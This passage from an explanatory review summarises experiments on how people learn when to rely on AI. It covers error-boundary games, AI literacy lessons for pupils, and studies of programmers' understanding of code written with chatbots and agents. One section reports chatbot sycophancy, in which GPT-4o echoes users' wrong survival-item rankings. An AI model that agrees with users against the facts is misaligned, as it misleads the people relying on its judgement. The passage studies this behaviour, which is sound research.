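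With these payoffs, a player should accept only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. At exactly 80%, the average gain of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents equals the average loss of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 cents.

Players saw the result of every decision, and on average they came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. For one player, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. The player first rejected Marvin's verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another loss on a small red circle, the player realised that colour didn't matter. Learning this two-word rule took dozens of rounds, and most of the player's bad decisions came before round 45.

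Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider.

Bansal and colleagues also found that players learned the boundary more easily when Marvin's errors were consistent. Suppose Marvin is wrong on 30% of small circles. A player should still reject all of its verdicts on them, because accepting one loses 2 cents on average. But the player will see Marvin get about seven in ten right, and may think the errors are bad luck.

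The game probably overstates how well people learn. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed. Chatbots are harder to learn than Marvin because their errors rarely follow a two-word rule and they can give different answers to the same question.

### When knowing how it works made people less careful

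People may not learn where a system fails from a description of how it works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) compared a description of what an AI writing assistant did with one of how it worked, in a study of 48 people who were about to write a cover letter with it. The researchers had set the assistant to occasionally make ungrammatical suggestions.

The people who learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. This is similar to the apartment experiments, in which people who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its worst predictions. The result fits the theory that understanding raises trust in good and bad outputs alike. The study had only 48 participants and needs repeating, but it is a direct counterexample to the claim that people who understand a system will oversee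 it better.

### Two lessons about chatbots

AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. Two experiments with school pupils seem to give conflicting results on whether teaching it helps.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read about how it works by predicting the next word, how to write a good prompt, what kinds of mistakes it makes and why those mistakes are hard to notice. This group spent about four minutes reading, and the others spent less than one.

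The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. The pupils could use the answer or solve the puzzle themselves. Those who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, and this difference was significant. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was therefore slightly higher among those who had read the lesson, at 44% compared with 41%.

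The lesson had included a screenshot of ChatGPT failing at a puzzle from the same competition archive as the test puzzles. Pupils could learn from this that ChatGPT makes mistakes on such puzzles, but they had to follow its reasoning to find out which of the eight answers were wrong. In one answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its conclusion.

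Pupils who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. The two groups together rejected 69 wrong answers and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Pupils who rejected a right answer could no longer solve the puzzle, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that followed. Overall, pupils solved 43% of the puzzles, less than the 50% they would have solved by accepting every answer.

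The experiment is too small to show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The lesson may simply have made pupils more suspicious of every answer. Puppart and Aru doubt this because general suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance, but their data do not rule out such a reduction.

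In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They then worked in small groups on exercises. In each one, they predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt if necessary.

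Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Suppose pupils had to explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer. The prompt "Why do spoons feel cold?" would probably produce an answer that doesn't compare the two materials.

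| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 36, aged 18 to 19 | 116, aged about 13 to 15 |
| How they were divided | At random | By class timetable |
| Lesson | Four-minute text with screenshots | Two-hour workshop with practice |
| Test | Eight puzzles, immediately afterwards | Six science problems, two days later |
| Chatbot | Screenshots of fixed answers | Live conversation |
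| Bad material accepted | Wrong answers: 48.7% with the lesson, 55.9% without | Incomplete prompts: 51.5% with the workshop, 66.7% without |
| Good material accepted | Right answers: 63.2% with the lesson, 80.9% without | Complete prompts: 74.4% with the workshop, 79.2% without |

The French pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts than the other pupils, but not significantly fewer complete ones. When they did accept an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

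These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments measured different things. A pupil can write an excellent prompt and still believe a wrong answer. Clerc and colleagues did not report how often pupils accepted right and wrong answers, so nobody knows whether the workshop reduced over-reliance or increased under-reliance.

The French pupils also had more opportunity to use what they had learned. They could reword a prompt or ask another question, as they had practised in the workshop. The Estonian lesson recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, but the pupils couldn't do this because they saw its answers only as screenshots. Their only alternative to accepting an answer was to solve the puzzle alone, which most of them couldn't do.

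The evidence for the workshop has other weaknesses. Timetables determined which whole classes attended, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. The workshop also did not clearly improve pupils' ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. Pupils who attended accepted fewer incomplete prompts, but the workshop's effect on these was not statistically significantly different from its effect on complete prompts.

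In both experiments, pupils' self-reports were a poor guide to their performance. The Estonian pupils who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but did not choose better. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking were unrelated to their scores.

### Training people to expect agreement

Some chatbot errors depend on what the user has already written. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A user who knows about this tendency can leave their opinion out of a prompt or ask the chatbot to criticise it.

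Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught such strategies to 32 adults who had little experience with chatbots and gave another 28 general advice on writing clear prompts. Both groups first watched a video that mentioned sycophancy, so the experiment tested what specific strategies added to a general warning.

Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after. On average, a participant's initial ranking included about two items that did not belong among the experts' top six. The more of these mistakes a participant made, the more GPT-4o's recommendations contained. GPT-4o might have made some of the same mistakes without seeing a participant's ranking, but the researchers didn't test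 this.

After users received the specific training, GPT-4o was less likely to copy the exact position of an item they had ranked wrongly, but no less likely to recommend the item. For example, if a user wrongly ranked a compass second, GPT-4o might also rank it second, or it might move the compass to fifth but still recommend it. The odds of it copying the exact position were about a quarter of those with general advice. Final rankings became no more accurate.

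Even the improvement is uncertain, because the group with the specific training copied more at the start and so had more room to improve. Participants had also written down a ranking before they opened the chat, which made it tempting to share that ranking. The strategies might help more if people asked for advice before forming an opinion.

### Teaching people about their own ability

A user deciding whether to follow an AI's advice also has to judge their own chances of being right. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial meant to improve this judgement. The 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions. They answered each question alone, saw the advice of an AI that was right on four questions in each set, and could then change their answer. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right.

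Between the two sets, half the participants completed a four-question tutorial with feedback. When they chose a wrong answer, the tutorial explained why it was wrong and why another was right. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so participants could see it fail as well as succeed.

Before the tutorial, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. He and colleagues concluded that overconfidence leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance could also explain the overestimates, because people who rejected good advice scored lower, and people with lower scores were more likely to have overestimated them.

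The tutorial appeared to make people's estimates more accurate. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on their decisions depended on how they had misjudged themselves:

| | Overestimated their score: before | After | Underestimated their score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
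| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

People who had overestimated themselves became somewhat better at choosing between their own answers and the AI's, although none of the gains were statistically significant after correction. People who had underestimated themselves became significantly worse. According to He and colleagues, the tutorial may have shown these people how capable they were and led them to feel superior to the AI.

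Chance is a simpler explanation for much of this. Suppose someone who usually gets four questions right estimates their score at four but happens to get five. They count as having underestimated themselves, and they will probably score lower next time with or without a tutorial. Likewise, people who were unlucky in the first set will probably score higher in the next. These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the tutorial's effect from luck evening out, either in people's scores or in the improvement in their estimates.

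People may also judge their own performance differently when they use chatbots. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people of every skill level overestimated their performance when they used ChatGPT, and that those with more AI literacy overestimated it more. A tutorial that corrects people's view of their unaided skill might not correct this overestimation.

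### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

Two of the same researchers and a new colleague then tried having people debug the AI (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024, *To Err Is AI!*). In their study, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave them its answer and highlighted the words that had influenced it most.

After judging ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants practised on eight more. They judged whether the AI's verdict was correct and changed any highlights they thought were misleading, then saw what they had missed. All participants then judged another ten reviews.

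The practice did not help people estimate how accurate the AI was or rely on it more appropriately. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they switched to the AI's verdict in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. They corrected their own mistakes with the AI's help less often and became no better at rejecting its mistakes.

The choice of practice cases may explain part of this. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them, partly to encourage a critical attitude, although it was wrong on only a fifth of the reviews in the main task. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing on average that it was right on about 58% of reviews, and the practice gave them no reason to raise that estimate. People who saw its mistakes first showed the clearest fall in reliance, but the order of the cases made no statistically significant difference.

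The AI's errors also didn't give people a clear pattern to learn. Marvin's players could work out a rule about small circles and apply it to the next one they saw. Someone who has seen an AI misjudge four hotel reviews knows that it makes mistakes, but may not be able to recognise the next mistake.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People use the same chatbot for many kinds of work, so what they learn about it in one task can mislead them in another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time when it checked grammar, 60% when it planned trips and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They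 also estimated how likely the AI was to be right in the next round.

People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of how often the AI was right started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational behaviour because they assume a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. But some carry-over is reasonable if people don't yet know how good the AI is at the new task, because a system that does well at one task may well be good at others.

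Within a task, people learned from each result, but too slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who treats an initial belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers. If *m* is the current belief, *n* is that number and *t* counts the answers seen in this task, then

change in belief = (result − *m*) / (*n* + *t*),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 60%, held as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, the belief should change by (0 − 0.6) / (9 + 1), or −6 percentage points, to 54%. Participants moved only about half as far as the formula predicted, which in this case would leave them at 57%.

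These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds by about 21% at the same level of self-confidence, while 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14% at the same level of belief. Teaching people how accurate a system is at a particular task should therefore change how often they use it for that task. The experiment could not show whether people also learn which answers to accept within a task, because the simulated AI's errors were random.

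### Which lessons change decisions

General facts about AI can change how often people accept its answers, but do little to help them decide which answers to accept. However, Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Like most earlier work on such lessons, that experiment used a simulated AI, so its text may have suited its task better than a general introduction to ChatGPT suits maths puzzles.

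More specific warnings tell people when to be careful. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, people over-relied on a model less after reading a short warning that it performs worse on data unlike the examples it learned from. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people were told how an AI performed on particular groups of cases, including where it tended to fail. Such descriptions could save users from having to learn this through mistakes, as Marvin's players did.

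Such descriptions improved people's performance in some conditions, depending on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong. The Estonian pupils usually couldn't make such corrections, so a lesson in solving puzzles might have helped them more than a better lesson about ChatGPT.

Practice with failures therefore seems most useful when the failures have a recognisable pattern and people also practise responding to them, as the French pupils did by rewriting prompts. Merely seeing mistakes made the Delft participants more sceptical but not more selective. The case for teaching people about their own ability is even weaker, because luck could explain much of the change after the 2023 tutorial.

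People can learn which of an AI's answers to check, and so make better decisions, without changing how much they trust it. In the experiments with descriptions of AI behaviour, people's ratings of how trustworthy and helpful the AI was did not change significantly.

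## Experiments on whether programmers understand code written with AI

The experiments described so far changed what people understood about an AI and then measured how they relied on it. Researchers who study programmers have also changed how much people rely on an AI and then tested how well they understand their own code. This understanding matters for future reliance because a programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code will struggle to check what an AI does to it next.

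People who write a program themselves learn how it works along the way, because they have to decide what each part does and usually break it a few times. With an AI, they can get working code without doing either.

### Learning a new library with a chatbot

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers. All used the programming language Python every week, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions.

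Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without help from AI. The people who had used the chatbot scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for less than an hour's work.

The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time. All its users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. But some users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Only the few who had the chatbot write everything were clearly faster, taking 19.5 minutes compared with about 23 for people without it.

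The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults, and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they plausibly attribute the result to chatbot users running into fewer errors. The median chatbot user ran into one error during the tasks, and the median person without the chatbot ran into three. Many of the errors involved Trio's central ideas. For instance, Python issues a warning if a programmer calls a Trio function without the keyword that makes the program wait for it. Programmers who track down the cause learn how Trio runs functions side by side, and chatbot users seldom had to. If this explanation is right, using the chatbot most hindered the learning of debugging, a skill people need to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

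### What the chatbot's users did

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the chatbot's users into six patterns.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
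| Had the chatbot write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the chatbot fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants chose these patterns themselves, so the table doesn't establish that asking for explanations improves scores. Someone who already understands similar libraries can ask good questions about concepts, while someone who is lost may paste in one error message after another. The people in the last row were also the slowest, which suggests they were struggling. The best score also comes from only two people.

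The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without the chatbot. But that group also had strong and weak members, so the fair comparison is with its stronger half, who must have averaged more than 67%. The 12 people's methods therefore may not have protected them from a loss. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations to find out whether doing so helps.

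Typing out the chatbot's code did not seem to help by itself either. People who did so took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin suggest that thinking about the code matters more than time spent on it, and mention the learning modes that some chatbots and coding tools now offer.

### An agent that edits the code itself

Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library that people could use in other programs, while *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood the program they had just made. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website with a game like noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board. Each player placed two symbols per turn and won by filling a row or column.

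Half the students had a coding agent, which edited their files directly and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and would give only short examples of syntax (the grammar of a programming language), so these students wrote most of their code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

Agent users finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The researchers had another AI model tailor the questions to each student's code, and found few errors in the samples they checked.

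| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users recognised their own code only slightly better than chance. Memory partly explains this, since people remember lines they typed themselves. Their lower score on identifying a snippet's purpose is more worrying, because they had the snippet in front of them.

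The two groups did equally well at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves without learning the code. The first explanation is doubtful, because both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong. If the second is right, agent users could still predict the effects of changes, which is one of the most useful parts of understanding code.

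The students had taken a short test of their web programming knowledge beforehand. Among those who used the agent, students who knew less produced first versions as accurate as those of students who knew more, but they understood less of what they had produced. Agent users who approved changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically (78% compared with 62%), but they had also known more to begin with. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

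### Why the extension result reverses

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a new way to win by taking all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. This time everyone had only the syntax chatbot. The task surprised most of them.

If the agent users understood their code less well, they should have found it harder to extend. In fact they did slightly better, by about 4 percentage points, although the difference was far from statistically significant (95% confidence interval −16 to +24). They had started with better code, which may have made up for their weaker understanding. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two influences. In percentage points of the extension task's requirements, the agent's estimated effects were

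17.7 (better first version) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8.

The result reverses if students are compared only with others whose first versions were equally accurate. The first term is then zero, and agent users are about 14 points behind.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the quiz scores. The researchers assigned the tools at random, but not the accuracy of the first version. With the chatbot, a student had to be fairly good to produce an accurate game, whereas almost anyone could do it with the agent. Comparing equally accurate games therefore tends to compare strong chatbot users with average agent users. The model adjusts for the students' scores on the earlier test, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure all of a student's programming skill.

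In the direct comparison, agent users were about as able to extend their websites as the other students, though the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference either way. The agent users had a better starting point but showed little benefit from it once they had to write code themselves.

Students had some idea of how well they understood their code. Their ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in quiz scores, and their ratings of how easily they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the extension task. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the students could generally predict how they would do. But the ratings leave most of the variation unexplained, and some of the match between ratings and performance may come from agent users knowing that they hadn't written the code. Agent users reported weaker understanding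 but still preferred the agent.

### Finding faults in one's own code

A more direct way to test whether people can check code is to put errors in it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers checked that the code worked, then made four changes to each piece the participant had produced and five to a ready-made solution to the third task. The changes, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition, let the program run but made it behave incorrectly.

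| | Written alone | Written with chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Planted changes found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

With the chatbot, people spent about ten minutes less writing, but half a minute more searching, and they missed about one more change for every three pieces of code. For programs this small, using the chatbot is worthwhile unless a missed error would have serious consequences. People also understood code they had produced with the chatbot much better than code they had never seen, so they had learned something from prompting and fitting the pieces together.

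Much of the advantage of writing alone came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the changes they found in code they had written alone, compared with 34% in code written with the chatbot. Out of 100 planted changes, they therefore found roughly 52 by memory and 36 by other means when they had written the code alone, and about 27 by memory and 53 by other means when they had used the chatbot.

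This limits what the result shows about checking an AI. Participants looked for the changes in the same session, but their memory of the code would have faded within weeks. The original code was also correct, so anyone who remembered it could notice an alteration. If the chatbot had made the mistake itself, participants would have had no correct version to remember. The experiment is a better test of whether people can find faults that someone introduces later.

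People who understand code less well could compensate by testing it more. Participants had time to spare, but Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference between how they checked the code they had written alone and the code they had written with the chatbot before handing it in. For example, 25 people ran the supplied tests on the code they had written alone, and 27 ran them on the code written with the chatbot. Ten participants admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially.

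Participants also rated how well they understood each solution. Of the 33, 18 gave both solutions the same rating, 12 rated the code they had written alone higher, and 3 rated the code written with the chatbot higher. As in the website experiment, higher ratings were associated with better performance.

### Reading code with an AI

Programmers also use AI to explain existing code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read six pieces of Java code, each 30 to 70 lines long. For half of the pieces, the students could ask Google's chatbot Gemini for help. They then answered four questions about each piece without Gemini, but with the code still on the screen.

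To measure mental workload, the researchers strapped a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer when students had Gemini, even excluding periods when the students were typing. They were still 6.9% longer during the questions, when students no longer had Gemini. Yet students rated the work as equally demanding with and without it.

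They also understood the code about equally well, averaging 3.22 correct answers out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without. About half of the scores were perfect, so the questions were too easy to show much benefit or loss.

White and colleagues think the extra work came from reading the code and managing the chatbot at the same time. They suggest that students then found the questions more tiring because they understood the code less well, though there is no sign of this in the students' scores. Extra effort can also mean that people are more engaged, and some of the students' extra effort may have come from looking back and forth between two screens. In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation tool built into the code editor with 18 people. Those who used it finished 26% faster and reported a lower workload. These workload reports may be unreliable, however,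 since White's students did not notice that they were working harder.

### Why writing and reading give different results

AI help lowered comprehension when people wrote code but made no measurable difference when they read code. These results are compatible because AI replaces different activities in the two cases. When an agent builds a game for a student, the student skips the work that would have taught them how the code runs. But a student who asks Gemini about 50 lines of Java can still read all of them. Students without AI also have less of an advantage in the reading task, since they didn't write the code either.

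An experiment that mixed the two tasks fits this explanation. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program of about 3,800 lines, first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but understood the existing program no better. None of the students had written that program, so they had less understanding to lose by using Copilot. However, they always used Copilot second, when they already knew the program a little, which could have hidden a loss of understanding.

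About a quarter of White's students said they had relied mainly on Gemini's explanations and only glanced at the code. One felt they had missed important information as a result. Harder questions, or questions asked once the code was hidden, might have shown a difference for these students.

The tests also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Balepur's students had to remember their code, while White's could look at it. Programmers at work can usually look at the code too, so quizzes based on memory probably overstate the practical loss.

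### From lost understanding to weaker checking

If people understand their code less after relying on an AI, they may check the AI's next piece of work less well, rely on it more, and so understand even less. Oertel's figures show how this could happen even to a sensible programmer. Suppose each piece of code has a 20% chance of containing an error, an uncaught error costs $10, the programmer's time costs 80 cents a minute, and the programmer would find and fix real errors at the same rate as participants found planted ones.

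| | Written alone | Written with chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check saves on average | $1.77 | $1.60 | $1.34 |
| What a check costs | $1.64 | $2.04 | $3.31 |

The programmer should check code they wrote alone but skip the check on code they wrote with the chatbot. If they skip it, they learn less about the code, and the next check moves towards the last column. When checking stops being worthwhile depends on the invented prices. If an error cost $100, all these checks would be worthwhile.

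No experiment here followed programmers through several rounds to see whether this happens, but some evidence supports the separate steps. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers work on unfamiliar code with GitHub Copilot. They grouped the developers by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. One developer passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution. These are observations of only ten people and don't show what caused the differences.

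Some developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said they no longer understood their code well enough to repair it. They gave bugs back to the AI and then ran regression tests, which repeat old checks to see whether a change has broken anything. The paper concludes that this lets a team keep maintaining its code but makes the team more dependent on AI.

Good tests could interrupt the cycle, because they can catch an error without anyone reading the code. But they don't detect a loss of understanding. Before the researchers in Oertel's experiment altered the code, all of it had passed their tests, including code that its authors understood poorly. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, Tavantzis and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* that the loss can go unnoticed as long as the code works. They suggest asking programmers to explain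 a change in their own words before it becomes part of the product.

### Short tasks and older models

These experiments show what happens within an hour or two. The participants had little reason to understand the code, since they wouldn't have to maintain it. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could, and the students in Balepur's experiment received course credit. Programmers who expect to be responsible for their code for years may read it more carefully, though deadlines may prevent this.

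Results from longer courses are less alarming. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies with a total of 1,069 people learning to program. When learners could use AI in the exam, those with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those without. When they couldn't, the difference was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24), perhaps because students on a course have time to practise and may use AI partly as a tutor. The ten studies varied a great deal, however, and some learners may have gained while others lost, even though the average difference was near zero.

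Most participants in these experiments were students, and the professionals in Shen and Tamkin's study were new to Trio. Experts who have an agent write familiar kinds of code have less to learn from writing it themselves. Records of real coding sessions are better evidence of whether such expertise still helps people succeed with agents.

The AI models were also much weaker than those programmers use now, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chatbot did, because users have less to do. A stronger model also makes fewer errors for people to learn from, but it may write clearer code. Among Balepur's agent users, those with shorter programs understood them better, although this may be because people who understand more ask for less.

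### Whether programmers still need to know every line

When agents write most of a program, developers may not have time to read all of it. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed 11,579 real coding sessions and found that developers who wanted to understand a system asked mostly about its behaviour and outputs, and less about what the code meant. When something broke, they tended to describe the symptoms or paste the error message and leave the AI to find the cause.

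By this standard, some of the quiz questions tested knowledge that programmers can do without. Programmers hardly need to recognise which of two equivalent snippets is theirs, because the program would behave the same with either. Agent users did worst on this question, but they predicted the effects of a change as well as the others did. A test suited to agents would measure whether people know what the program should do in unusual cases, and whether they notice when it does something else.

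Such knowledge can't always replace reading the code. In Balepur's experiment, a player could discover by playing that the game didn't detect a full column. But a website that stores passwords unsafely may work normally until someone steals them. Somebody has to inspect the code to find that fault, or know to have an AI or a security tool check for it.

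## Designs for transparent tutors and coding tools, and how they tested

Designers can try to protect people's understanding by changing what an AI tool reveals and withholds. Some designs tell users about the AI, such as how accurate it is or which parts of its output are doubtful. Others help users learn the subject, for example by giving a hint about a maths problem instead of the solution. A student who follows the hints may understand the maths well but still not know when the tutor makes mistakes.

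Most tools marketed as helping people understand teach the subject rather than how the AI works. They could still improve reliance by helping users spot the AI's errors, but researchers have to test this separately, because a maths exam doesn't measure whether students would reject a chatbot's wrong answer.

### Telling students how accurate a grader is

In a 2021 study by Hsu and others, some students wrongly believed that an AI grader only looked for keywords, and mistaken beliefs like this often led them to answer badly. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting such beliefs would change students' attitudes.

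The 155 participants were taking an introductory programming course for students of other subjects. They read short pieces of code and described in plain English what each one did. GPT-4 graded their descriptions and gave written feedback. Of these participants, 81, chosen at random, first read a statement about the grader. According to the statement, the grader judged the overall meaning of an answer, was about as accurate as human graders and was occasionally wrong. They then took a quiz on the statement, with several attempts at each question. Beside each exercise, they also saw how accurate the grader had been on that exercise and how many earlier answers the researchers had tested it on. The other 74 students learned only that an AI would grade them.

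Students who had read the statement rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others (*p* = 0.03). They did not like the grader more, and were no more willing to let it grade their exams. The two groups did about equally well on a short test of describing code.

Perceived accuracy was the only one of nine survey answers that differed significantly. If the statement had no effect, nine independent questions would still produce at least one significant difference 37% of the time. The effect is probably real, because the question was about almost exactly what the students had just read, but for the same reason it isn't very informative.

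Orgill and colleagues did not measure reliance, which here would mean whether students accepted correct grades and disputed wrong ones. Their statement advised students to reword an answer if the grader rejected it. It gave no advice to students whose wrong answers the grader had accepted, and who therefore had no reason to recheck them. Orgill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which accepting wrong answers harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect the grader when it marked them right.

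The accuracy figures may also have looked more precise than they were. The researchers aimed to test the grader on at least 20 earlier answers per exercise. If it graded 16 out of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

### Highlighting code that may be wrong

A programmer can't use a coding tool's overall accuracy to work out which lines to check. The tool could highlight doubtful passages, as a word processor underlines possible spelling mistakes, but it needs some way to choose them.

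The easiest signal to use is the model's own probabilities. A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The tool can highlight the tokens the model gave a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens a programmer would probably need to edit.

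The two signals differ because a token can be improbable without being wrong. If a model is naming a variable and gives "total", "sum" and "result" a probability of 30% each, whichever it picks will look doubtful, although all three would work. A common mistake can also have a high probability, because similar code appears often in the model's training data. In one of the experiment's tasks, the model's code added an unwanted zero to every answer. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the likely-edit highlight marked only the zero.

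Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short pieces of faulty Python code, which the researchers had obtained from OpenAI's Codex model in June 2022. They had up to ten minutes for each piece and saw a different kind of highlighting each time.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
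| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

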